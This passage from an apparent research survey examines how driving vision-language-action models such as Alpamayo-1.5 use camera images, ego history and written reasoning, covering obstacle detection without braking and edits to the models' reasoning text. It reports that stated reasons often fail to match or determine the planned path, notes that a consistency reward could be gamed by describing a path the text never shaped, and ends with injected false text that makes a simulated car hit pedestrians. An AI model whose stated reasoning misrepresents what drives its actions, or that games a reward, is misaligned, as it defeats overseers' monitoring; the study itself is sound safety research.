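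Motzkus and Bernhard also use relevance propagation to draw a heat map for each feature. These maps can help with naming features, but they have the same problems as other heat maps. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that GTRS's convolutional layers can produce strong scores in the centre of the image, which may hide the feature's real signal, and that a feature for weather or lighting has no particular place to highlight. They conclude that a complete dictionary of clearly named features is generally not feasible.

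A feature's name is more convincing if people can use it to correctly predict how the feature will respond to new scenes. If feature 58 means "car ahead", its activation should rise when someone adds a car in the lane, and stay the same when they add one parked in a side street. A second person could make these predictions from the name alone, before seeing the results.

### Patching across time steps

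Patching a driving model with memory requires specifying a time as well as a location in the network. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) does this for a text model by defining each patch by layer and step, then widening the window from the first step to the first four. The same approach could be applied to a planner, using frames instead of steps.

Patching a model's memory at a single frame can understate its effect if the steering is measured later. Take the earlier one-number memory, h(t) = 0.9 h(t−1) + 0.1 x(t), where the steering equals h. With a parked van in view for a long time, h is 1, and with no van it is 0. If we copy h = 0 from the run without the van into a single frame of the run with it, the steering drops to 0. But the camera still shows the van, so h rises to 0.10, 0.19 and 0.27 in the next three frames, and reaches 0.65 after ten. Measuring the steering only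 at that tenth frame would show about a third of the true effect. Replacing h in every frame keeps the steering at 0.

Replacing too many activations causes a different problem, because the model may just repeat the recorded behaviour. Grant and colleagues recorded a robot policy's activations during one task, then wrote them into the same policy at every step of another task. With π0.5, the arm followed the recorded task's movements in 99.6% of episodes. In a test with a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording, and the arm still acted at the old position. They conclude that the policy ties its movements to fixed coordinates. But they overwrote late layers at all the positions that produce actions, so the new scene had little chance to affect the movement. Simply replaying the recorded commands would produce similar behaviour. A driving planner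 with all its late activations replaced would likewise repeat an old drive.

A more informative test would replace only the stored memory, or only the features of older frames, and keep the current frame. Both runs should have the same ego motion, since a memory laid out as a map of the road is tied to the car's position. The matched simulator scenes of Cercola and colleagues meet this condition because they differ only in whether the obstacle is present. One test could combine the memory from the scene with the obstacle and the current image from the empty scene, and a second could do the reverse. Comparing these with the two unmodified runs would show whether the planner brakes in response to the current image, the memory, or only when both contain the obstacle.

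No one appears to have published such an experiment on a model that drives from camera images. Motzkus and Bernhard found two GTRS features that seem to respond to the lead car at two different moments, but they did not swap activations between those moments. Panda and colleagues left editing across several frames to future work.

The closest work is on other kinds of model. *Words in Motion* (2024) alters how a model that forecasts road users' motion internally encodes their past movement. Setting the speed control to −50 cut the forecast speed by roughly 50%. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes an experiment by other researchers on a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They could read the network's moves from its memory about 50 steps in advance, and changing that memory changed its later moves. A similar result for a driving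 planner would show that it was acting on a remembered plan, and the investigator could then check whether a new obstacle in the current image overrides that plan.

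## Information the model holds but does not act on

A driving model can detect an obstacle in its lane and still plan a path through it. Cercola and colleagues studied this failure in Alpamayo-1.5, a version of NVIDIA's VLA released in March 2026. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the model's public data sheet, lists 8.2 billion parameters for the vision-language model and 2.3 billion for the network that generates the trajectory. The study separates three conditions for braking in time:

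- Availability: a decoder can recover the presence of the hazard from the model's visual activations.
- Authority: changing the hazard, and nothing else, changes the plan.
- Action-side sufficiency: the trajectory generator can produce a safe plan when someone imposes the necessary constraint on it.

Each condition needs a different fix. If the hazard is missing from the visual activations, the model needs better cameras or better vision training. If the generator can't plan a stop, it needs to learn how. If the hazard is in the activations and the generator can plan a stop, but the plan barely responds to the hazard, the fault is in the connection between the activations and the generator. Cercola and colleagues call this a perception-action binding gap.

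They define authority as

Δ(e) = D( q(o₁, e), q(o₀, e) )

where o₁ and o₀ are the images with and without the hazard, e is the ego history, q is the distribution of planned trajectories, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. In practice they use simpler measures, such as how far the car plans to travel. They call authority insufficient when the hazard moves the plan much less than another input does and the plan still hits the obstacle.

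D counts any change in the plan, including a swerve towards a pedestrian. In *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark that adds hazards to driving scenes, some plans change a lot but in the wrong direction, and others avoid the hazard but pass too close to it. So a measure of authority needs to be used together with a measure of safety.

### Why one condition does not guarantee another

Suppose a planner scores driving on as 0 and stopping as h − 2, where h is 1 if an obstacle is present and 0 if not. Stopping scores either −1 or −2, so the planner always drives on, even though you can tell from the stopping score whether there is an obstacle. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to show that a model can keep information in its final scores without ever acting on it.

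Trained networks also hold information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with this task, but a decoder still recovered it from the models' activations with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy fell to 60% to 63% in models that started from random word representations instead of pretrained ones. Alpamayo also builds on a pretrained model, so it may have learned to represent obstacles before it learned to drive.

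Conversely, a weak decoder can miss information that controls a model's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count shapes. They copied the middle-layer activation of one shape in a two-shape image into the same position in a one-shape image. The model's count changed from 1 to 2, although a linear decoder could recover little about the count from such activations. In the last layers, the decoder was over 90% accurate, but copying the activation had no effect. The middle layers must therefore carry something about the count that the decoder missed.

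Whether a planner can brake enough to avoid an obstacle is separate from whether it has or uses information about that obstacle. A planner with covered cameras has no information about the obstacle ahead, but it can still brake if an engineer imposes a stopping point. A planner that chooses among 50 stored trajectories may switch to the slowest as soon as an obstacle appears, and the car may still hit the obstacle because none of the 50 stops in time.

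### Obstacles that Alpamayo-1.5 detects and hits

Cercola and colleagues placed six kinds of stationary object in the car's lane in CARLA, 8 to 30 metres ahead. They built 144 such scenes at six sites and 91 at six new sites with different roads and surroundings. They paired each scene with a version that had the same ego history but no object. The model sampled six trajectories per scene.

The decoder that distinguished these scenes from their empty twins with an AUROC of 0.998 read the visual part of the model's cache, which stores activations from earlier processing. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee et al., 2026) found that the trajectory generator of the earlier Alpamayo 1 reads this cache directly, without a separate interface. If version 1.5 works the same way, its generator had access to the information the decoder used.

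Even so, plans entered the space occupied by the obstacle in every scene when the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away. Over all distances, 58.1% of trajectories did so at the first six sites and 65.0% at the new ones. Most plans at 8 metres braked nearly to a stop, but too late. The obstacle therefore influenced the plans, though not enough to keep them out of the space it occupied.

A single plan can look worse than the resulting drive, because a car that replans may correct itself. Cercola and colleagues tested whether this happens in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, using reconstructions of real drives. When they placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 scenes, front collisions rose from about one scene in four to about four in five. At the relevant replanning steps, gentle braking of 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would have been enough to stop.

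A stricter test used a car already in the recording. In 38 scenes, the car ahead either drove on as recorded or stopped at a place it had passed through. The model never touched the moving car. In the 24 scenes where only braking could avoid the stopped car, the model drove about 2 m/s slower than in the original run but still hit the car in 13. The published percentages imply three more collisions in the other 14 scenes, where the original run had steered clear of that spot or never reached it. Some collisions may therefore come from a changed path as well as from weak braking.

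### Speed depends on history, steering more on the cameras

Cercola and colleagues tested Alpamayo on 120 recorded clips from US roads, chosen for moderate speeds and real curves. As noted earlier, they found that ego history outweighs the cameras by about ten to one for the model's speed, but by much less for its steering. In separate tests, they blanked the cameras, removed the whole history, removed only the turning part of the history, and replaced the model's written reasoning with another clip's. In each test, they averaged the six sampled trajectories before measuring the change.

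Those two changes affected speed even less than blanking the cameras did, and swapping the reasoning had the smallest effect. On another 120 clips, which NVIDIA had marked as unusual because of roadworks, crowds of pedestrians or odd vehicle behaviour, history affected speed about 12 times as much as the cameras did.

So different inputs drive throttle and steering. This makes sense for ordinary driving, since a car usually keeps its speed from one second to the next, but only the images show where the road will bend.

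The cameras may matter even more to steering than these figures suggest. If the researchers measured steering by how far the car moved sideways from its starting direction, a change in planned speed would also count as a change in steering. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, a car at 10 m/s moves about 20 metres sideways in 6.4 seconds, while a car at 5 m/s with the wheel at the same angle moves only 5 metres. Comparing the model's acceleration and curvature outputs directly would avoid the problem.

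The tenfold effect on speed is weaker evidence of a fault than it looks, for the same reason as VAD's large response to false speeds. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the original design, the model computes its path by adding up accelerations from a starting speed, so it needs the car's current speed. Jeon and colleagues report that Alpamayo 1 receives 16 past positions covering about a second and a half, but images from only the last 0.3 seconds, which give little basis for estimating speed. Without the positions, the model has no reliable starting speed. If it plans for a parked car when the car is travelling at 10 m/s, the end of the plan can move by 64 metres, even if the model reacts perfectly to obstacles.

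Removing the history also gives the model an unnatural input, and Cercola and colleagues don't say what they replaced it with, if anything. Filling it with zeros, filling it with an average, or dropping its tokens entirely could give different results.

A third comparison used 273 moments from real drives with a stationary object ahead. The planned distance had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and 0.009, indistinguishable from zero, with the distance to the object. But most of these objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, which a careful human driver would also pass without braking, so the low correlation is not a sign of danger.

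The matched scenes are the best evidence that the obstacle only weakly influences the model's output, because they keep the history fixed and vary only the obstacle. They also show that the model responds too little to the obstacle to drive safely, whatever effect other inputs have.

### Imposing a stop

Weak braking could still mean that the generator can't produce anything better. Alpamayo's generator starts from random actions and refines them in steps, a method called flow matching. Cercola and colleagues added a push towards braking at each step, without changing any of the network's weights:

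xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt · v(xₖ) − ηₖ ∇E(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the unfinished trajectory, v is the network's own correction, and ηₖ sets the strength of the push. E is a penalty that grows mainly with how far the plan runs past a safe stopping point. The researchers meant this as a diagnosis rather than a braking system, and they calculated the stopping point from the obstacle's exact position and length, which a car on the road wouldn't have.

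With the constraint, the share of trajectories entering the obstacle's space fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the first six sites, and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. At the first six, all the remaining cases were at 8 metres, where cars and trucks leave no room to stop. If the scenes were spread evenly over the four distances tested, more than half of the trajectories at 8 metres still failed with the constraint. Those scenes provide little evidence about binding. The scenes at 12 metres provide more, because the plans entered the obstacle's space in all of them without the constraint and in none with it.

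In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, contacts fell from 13 to none with the constrained model. It stopped a median of 18 metres from the obstacle, far earlier than a person would.

This test shows that the model's output format can represent a safe plan, but it is less clear how much the network contributed. A strong enough push would make almost any generator brake, even one with random weights. The push fades towards the end of the process, so the network had some opportunity to undo the braking, but it didn't. Turning the push off completely for the last few steps would be a cleaner test. The unconstrained plans at 8 metres are simpler evidence of sufficiency, since most of them slowed nearly to a stop.

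Cercola and colleagues also argue that choosing the best of the model's six samples would not have been enough, because they report that all six entered the obstacle's space in 21.5% of the real scenes. But elsewhere they give a rate of only 2.50% for individual plans in their real scenes. The two figures can't both describe the same plans, so this part of the argument needs clarification.

They then replaced the exact obstacle position with estimates decoded from the model's visual cache. One decoder used summary statistics of the image activations, and another kept track of where in the image each activation came from.

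| Source of the obstacle's position | Trajectories entering its space, first six sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| Exact position | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Summary of the wide front camera | 13.4% | 28.6% |
| The same plus the telephoto camera | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Wide front camera, with image locations kept | 16.3% | 11.7% |

The 13.4% in the third row is slightly better than the result with the exact position, but that version also shortened plans on empty roads by 4.63 metres. The other versions had no measured shortening on empty roads. The last row is the most informative because it shows that the cache holds information about the obstacle's presence and approximate distance, even at unfamiliar sites.

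### What the decoder had found

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a decoder may read information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. Cercola and colleagues accept this limit and treat their decoder only as evidence that the information is available. This is enough for their argument, which concerns information the model fails to use.

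Deciding which information was available to the model is harder. In CARLA, the decoder only had to distinguish an obstacle from an empty road. When the researchers applied it unchanged to the reconstructed real scenes, it no longer separated scenes with a hazard from those without. Refitting it helped, but it still distinguished vehicles from empty road more easily than stopped vehicles from moving ones. A driver following another car needs the second distinction. Some of the 13 closed-loop contacts may therefore have occurred because the model lacked the information that the car ahead had stopped, rather than because it failed to act on it.

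*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, supports this possibility. It inserted rendered pedestrians and parked cars into real recordings, in every camera view and past frame. Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning described the inserted car as stationary in only 33% of cases, and the newer Alpamayo 2's did so in 24%. This evidence is indirect, because a model might represent that a car has stopped without writing it down. With pedestrians, the reasoning nearly always named the person and called for slowing or stopping. The binding gap therefore explains failures with pedestrians better than failures with stopped cars.

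### Real roads and real pedestrians

Every hazard in the study by Cercola and colleagues was simulated or reconstructed. A model trained on real images might react less to rendered objects because they look unfamiliar. The inserted objects in ReactBench-AD reduce this concern, since everything else in the image is real. Seeing a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead had a substantial but clearly insufficient effect on Alpamayo-1.5's plans. It raised the share of collision-free plans by 36 percentage points, but 62% of plans still ended in a collision. This was the best result of any model in the test.

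Tests with real pedestrians gave similar results. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took recordings with a pedestrian near the car's path and edited the person out. They scored how much seeing the pedestrian improved the plan's safety, on a scale from −1 to 1. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 0.01, while the recorded human path scored 0.57. Across six models, there were 787 cases in which the plan made without seeing the pedestrian came within a metre of the person's position. When the pedestrian was visible, only 15 of those plans (1.9%) moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance.

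These cases answer the objection about synthetic pedestrians but raise a smaller one about synthetic speeds. The cars in most of the recordings were standing still, so the researchers gave the models false speeds of 4 and 8 m/s to create a need to react. A model that receives several frames, such as Alpamayo, therefore gets images from a stationary car and motion input describing a moving one. At the recorded speeds, there were only 53 relevant cases, with one genuine avoidance. The plans covered only 2.5 seconds, so the test would miss later braking.

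### Similar failures, uncertain causes

Cercola and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two other models. One of them, Senna, outputs a driving decision in words instead of a path. Its decision was to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not an obstacle was present, although its output often described the stopped vehicle. Changing its speed input, however, changed how often it braked.

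VaVAM plans from video and receives no ego status. In closed loop, it and Alpamayo collided in the same scenes at the same rate, and VaVAM left the road in most runs. VaVAM's plans entered the obstacle's space much less often than Alpamayo's, but VaVAM tended to move sideways, which counted as avoidance even when the path was unusable. The lower rate therefore does not show that removing the speed input solves the problem.

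VaVAM scored perfectly on the same measure in the repeated-frame test described earlier, with no intrusions, because its plans were too short to reach the obstacle. Reporting the planned distance on a matching empty road would reveal this, since those plans would also be too short.

The three models differ in training data, cameras, outputs and use of language, so comparing them isn't enough to identify a common cause. But ego-status input can't be the only reason for such failures, because VaVAM has no such input and collides as often as Alpamayo. VaVAM may still infer its speed from the video, however.

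ReCogDrive, a VLA that Theodoridis and colleagues also tested, suggests that the problem lies in generating the trajectory. The researchers sampled 32 trajectories for each of 300 scenes with an inserted hazard. Only 1.3% of the scenes yielded any safe trajectory, which left further reinforcement learning little to build on. They then trained only the part that generates the trajectory, using artificial braking paths, and left the vision-language model unchanged. To keep the model from braking at any sign of editing, they included the same objects placed safely off the car's path.

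Seeing the hazard raised the share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points before this training and by 41.4 points afterwards. The score on ordinary NAVSIM driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The vision-language model was unchanged, so it must already have supplied enough information to brake. But the retrained part both reads the visual information and produces the path, so the training could have improved authority, sufficiency or both. Imposing a braking constraint on the original version, as Cercola and colleagues did with Alpamayo, would help distinguish these possibilities.

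Ordinary training data may be part of the reason a model detects an obstacle but doesn't brake for it. Across ReCogDrive's published training stages, the safety gained from seeing a stationary car two seconds ahead fell from 10.4 to 4.9 to 3.3 points at speeds below 20 km/h, while the NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 86.5 to 90.8. The first two stages also use different trajectory generators, so training may not explain all of the change between them. Human drivers rarely approach a stopped obstacle at speed, and Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes. A model can therefore imitate recorded human driving well without learning to brake for the obstacles it detects. Training Alpamayo-1.5 on more approaches to stopped obstacles, with its vision-language model frozen, would test whether this explanation also applies to that model.

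## Written reasoning as a cause of the trajectory

A driving VLA may write a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" before it plans a path. That sentence may not be the reason for the braking that follows, because the part of the model that generates the trajectory also receives the images and the ego history. Investigators can test the sentence's effect by changing it and comparing the resulting paths. When Cercola and colleagues gave Alpamayo-1.5 the reasoning from another clip, its speed changed less than after any other change they made. Other studies have tested the text more closely, and their results seem to conflict.

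### How the text reaches the trajectory

Models connect written reasoning to the trajectory in different ways. AutoVLA writes its text and then continues the same sequence with tokens that represent movements, so each movement can depend on every word. Alpamayo writes a single sentence, which reaches its trajectory network through stored activations, as the images do. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene and compresses the result into one vector for its planner. According to Manalu and colleagues, OmniDrive's planner doesn't take the written reasoning as input, so no edit to the text could change its path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes similar models, which are designed to produce text and trajectory from shared visual features partly because writing out reasons is too slow for real-time driving.

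Checking whether the text agrees with the path can't distinguish these designs. Suppose braking is

b = (1 − w)v + wt

where v = 1 if the visual activations indicate a hazard, t = 1 if the text calls for braking, and w is the weight of the text. In ordinary driving the model writes its text from the same images, so t nearly always equals v, and b equals v whatever w is. If an investigator sets t to 0 and leaves v at 1, braking falls by exactly w.

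### Edits measured against blank cameras

Manalu and colleagues made this kind of change in four models. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and generated the path again with the same images, ego history and random seed. For each edit, they either deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, inserted a decision from another scene, negated the decision with a fixed template, or had a language model rewrite it so that "nudge left" became "nudge right".

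Any new wording might shift the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase that kept the meaning, and subtracted its effect:

Δ = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

D is the average distance between two paths. The table gives Δ as a percentage of the distance the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras. DriveLM adds language annotations to nuScenes scenes, and PhysicalAI-AV is NVIDIA's own driving dataset.

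| Model and data | Camera response | Text deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Decision negated | Decision rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 2.37 m | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 2.41 m | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | 4.4% | −0.7% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 2.58 m | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 3.24 m | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 14.9% |
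| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 3.28 m | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 18.3% | 19.5% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text with a different meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 did the reverse. Deleting its reasoning moved its path barely more than paraphrasing it did, but stating a false decision in the reasoning moved the path by up to 0.64 metres on average. Deletion probably has little effect because the images already contain what a true sentence would add.

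Subtracting the shift caused by paraphrasing makes these effects look somewhat smaller than they are, because distances in different directions don't add up directly. If new wording moves the path half a metre sideways and new meaning moves it half a metre forwards, the total shift is 0.71 metres. Subtracting the 0.5 metres due to wording leaves only 0.21 metres for meaning.

### How much is a fifth of the camera response?

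A percentage of the camera response is hard to interpret without knowing how strong that response is. The cameras affect Alpamayo-1.5's planned speed far less than ego history does, so an edit to the reasoning text could match their whole effect on speed and still hardly slow the car. But part of the camera response may come from blank images being unusual inputs, which would make the text look weaker than it is.

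Converting the distance into braking shows roughly how large it is. A car that brakes at a steady rate a falls behind its original plan by ½at², which averages aT²/6 over a plan of T seconds. For Alpamayo's 6.4-second plans, 0.64 metres corresponds to about 0.1 m/s², less than a tenth of the braking in an ordinary stop at a traffic light. The car could still brake hard in a few scenes, since 0.64 metres is an average, and some of the edits concern steering instead.

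A better yardstick would be the path the model plans when the edited sentence is true. Theodoridis and colleagues' paired scenes, with and without an obstacle inserted in the car's path, could provide this. They combined each set of images with the reasoning written for each scene, giving four combinations, and counted collisions with an obstacle two seconds ahead. In both Alpamayo-1.5 and Alpamayo 2, showing the model the obstacle improved safety more than describing it in the text did. When the obstacle was visible, plans were also safer with the reasoning written for that scene than with the reasoning for the empty road. But most plans still ended in collision even when the text explicitly instructed the model to stop immediately.

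### Reacting to words without their meaning

D has no direction, so the figures from Manalu and colleagues don't show whether the change in path matched the new sentence. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured direction as well in *VLADriveBench*. They replaced the models' text on empty roads in the CARLA simulator and recorded how far ahead each model then planned to drive. As a check, they passed each model's own text through the same procedure, and the path didn't change at all.

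Alpamayo-1.5 changed its plans in the direction the text implied. Text about a pedestrian shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres, and text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the model drove with the car text inserted at every step, it had covered 20.1 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds. The small shifts add up because each slower plan lowers the starting speed for the next one. A one-step measurement can therefore understate how much a persistent error in the text would affect driving.

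The simulated images may exaggerate these effects. Alpamayo learned from real video, and Nguyen and colleagues expect its vision to be weaker in CARLA, which would give the text more influence. They therefore treat the effect sizes as upper bounds.

ORION learned from CARLA images, so it doesn't have this problem. Text does affect ORION's path, but evidently not through its meaning. Inserting a passage of ORION's own writing at every step shortened the planned distance by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres. Manalu and colleagues similarly found that filler moved ORION's path while a rewritten decision had no measurable effect. Yet when Nguyen and colleagues compared unedited text with the car's behaviour, ORION had the best agreement of their three models.

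### Announced turns and removed objects

Manalu and colleagues found a similar difference between agreement and influence. In cases where a model's unedited text described a move to the left or right, they checked which side the planned path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 cases, and the earlier Alpamayo R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance.

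Inserting a decision from another scene into AutoVLA's text barely changed its path, so the model's good record doesn't show that the text steers the car. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left can determine both what the model writes and the turn it makes.

Alpamayo's poor record may partly reflect how the test defines left and right. Some of Alpamayo's sentences describe small moves, such as nudging past a stopped truck. On a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that travels 60 metres ends up 3.6 metres to the right of its original heading, so the test would count a half-metre nudge to the left as a contradiction. The car may also have returned to the middle of its lane after the nudge by the end of the plan. The test would be fairer if it measured the largest sideways move relative to the lane.

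Manalu and colleagues also removed from the images the object that each model had given as its reason, then had the model generate new text and a new path. They tested 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. The new text no longer cited the missing object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. The path didn't always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, but the planned path stayed almost the same. They don't report how often this happened, and the unedited ego history may have kept some of the paths from changing.

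### Active, dormant and distractor objects

To judge whether a stated reason is a good one, we need to know which objects ought to matter. *CausalDriveBench* sorts the visible objects in nuScenes scenes by their effect on the car:

- An active object is one whose absence over the past two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading.
- A dormant object has no such effect now, but could gain one within half a second through a single realistic change.
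- A distractor is visible but does neither.

For a car driving through a green light, the light is active, a pedestrian waiting at the crossing is dormant, and a car parked on the shoulder is a distractor. The dormant class is useful for attribution in general because it covers cases like a child standing at the kerb, which a purely physical test of relevance, like the one in *CADET*, can miss.

The labels are judgements, because nobody can repeat a recorded drive without the pedestrian. A language model proposed them, and human reviewers corrected the labels in 46% of the scenes. When two annotators independently labelled the same 50 samples, they agreed well on distractors (0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on dormant objects (0.63).

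The benchmark has 7,285 questions about these objects. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, less than the 45.8% expected from guessing, though the scoring counts unparseable answers as wrong. Across 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and trajectory error was about −0.1, and the paper concludes that language and planning are decoupled. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether any one model's text influences its trajectory.

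### Why two tests of the same model disagree

*CausalDriveBench* tested that influence in a scene where the car accelerates through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with five texts that called for caution, emergency braking, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. They repeated the test with the images, the ego history, or both hidden. Alpamayo-1.5's path showed no measurable change in any of these conditions. OpenREAD, another driving VLA, planned different paths for the different texts only when its images were hidden. The paper calls the reasoning "functionally decorative" for driving.

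Manalu and colleagues found a clear effect in the same model, and differences between the experiments could account for much of the conflict:

| | Manalu and colleagues | *CausalDriveBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 349 events, three random seeds | One |
| Data | PhysicalAI-AV, the model's native format | nuScenes |
| Edits | Decision reversed or replaced, with a paraphrase control | Five invented rationales |
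| Measure | Distance in metres | Visual comparison of plotted paths |

One scene is too few to rule out an effect that varies between scenes. If a false sentence moved the path by 3.2 metres in a fifth of scenes and not at all in the rest, the average would be the 0.64 metres that Manalu and colleagues measured, and a scene chosen at random would show no effect four times out of five. A change in speed is also easy to miss on a plot. The largest average shift at the end of the path was 2.1 metres, about 3.5% of the length of a 60-metre plan.

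Oddly, though, the path didn't change even when the images and history were hidden and the inserted text was the only information left about the scene. Perhaps the new text never reached the trajectory network. The researchers could check this by using the same procedure to find at least one text that does change the path. Another result in the same paper also fits poorly with the idea that language has no effect on the path. When the question put to Alpamayo-1.5 included a changed premise, such as a red light, its path stayed essentially the same in only 34% of 1,000 cases. However, the path moved in the right direction in only 16.8% of cases, and some of the other changes may come from random sampling or from the different time window that many of the questions use.

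All of these experiments are consistent with the written reason having a limited effect on the path when Alpamayo-1.5 has working cameras and its ego history. The written reason therefore can't serve as an account of what determined the driving. But it is hard to maintain that the text has no influence on the model, because Manalu, Nguyen, Theodoridis and their colleagues found the opposite.

### When bad images change both the reason and the path

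Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, degraded the images and left the text alone. They ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 clips with four levels of noise, two levels of artificial fog, and images that were too dark or too bright. The model's written reason changed in 34% of the runs. In those runs, the path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same word for word.

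These distances are larger than the typical shift at each point of the path, because the formula takes the square root of the summed squared distances over all 64 points. Dividing by 8 gives a typical shift per point of about 2.7 metres when the reason is changed and 0.5 metres when it is not. By the same conversion, the paper's 5-metre threshold for an unsafe deviation is about 0.6 metres per point, well short of the multi-lane departure the paper mentions.

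Priyadershi and Frtunikj say that the link is correlational. Fog that hides the car in front, for example, could change the sentence and the path separately. Random sampling could also contribute. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before each run, but a sentence of a different length uses a different number of random draws. If the trajectory network takes its starting noise from the same random sequence, a new sentence changes the path even when its meaning has no effect. The results for the mildest image noise fit this explanation. About 18% of reasons changed and 19% of paths crossed the threshold, but the average error against the human path rose by only a centimetre. Resetting the seed again just before generating the trajectory would show how much of the gap remains.

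A change in the written reason could be a useful warning of a large shift in the trajectory, even if it doesn't cause the shift. Under the mildest noise, the reason changed in 78.7% of the cases with a large shift, and gave a false alarm in 4.1% of the other cases. But detecting the change requires a clean copy of the degraded images, which a car in fog doesn't have.

The same study also limited the model to a single token so that it could not write its reason. Average error across all conditions rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. The reasoning may help, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj note that they changed the length of the text as well as its content. In Manalu and colleagues' tests of Alpamayo R1, deleting the text moved the path 0.22 metres more than paraphrasing it did, while filler of the normal length moved it only 0.03 metres more than paraphrasing. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore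 come from the absence of text, regardless of what it would have said.

### Training the reason and the action to agree

NVIDIA has tried to strengthen the link between written reasoning and trajectory through training. In *Alpamayo-R1*, reinforcement learning rewards the quality of the reasoning, the quality of the trajectory, and the consistency between them. A model could earn the consistency reward without using its text, by learning to describe the path it would have planned anyway. Researchers can check for this by editing a false sentence into the text, because only a model that uses the text should respond more strongly to the sentence after training.

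Written reasoning affects the path more in Alpamayo-1.5 than in Alpamayo R1. Inserting another scene's decision moved the path by 14.5% of the camera response in 1.5 and 2.2% in R1, and Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in R1. Manalu and colleagues say the only difference between the models is that 1.5 received reinforcement learning, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data. The cause of the improvement is uncertain until someone tests the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

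Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, reward consistency at every step. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether the scene description fits the images, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. On drives in Germany, which the training data did not include, 61.4% of outputs passed every check, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17. Google's Gemini supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and also graded the final outputs, so some of the gain may reflect a closer match to how Gemini grades.

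They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model gave both a suitable reason and a suitable path in 7.6% of them (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. This difference is too small to support a conclusion. Foutter and colleagues accept that text must be consistent with the action to determine it, but that consistency alone is not enough.

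The more control text has over the car, the more harm it can do when it is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles in front of Alpamayo-1.5 in the simulator and inserted a false claim that the road was clear, along with an instruction to accelerate. The car had stopped every time when it used its own text, but with the inserted text it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane.
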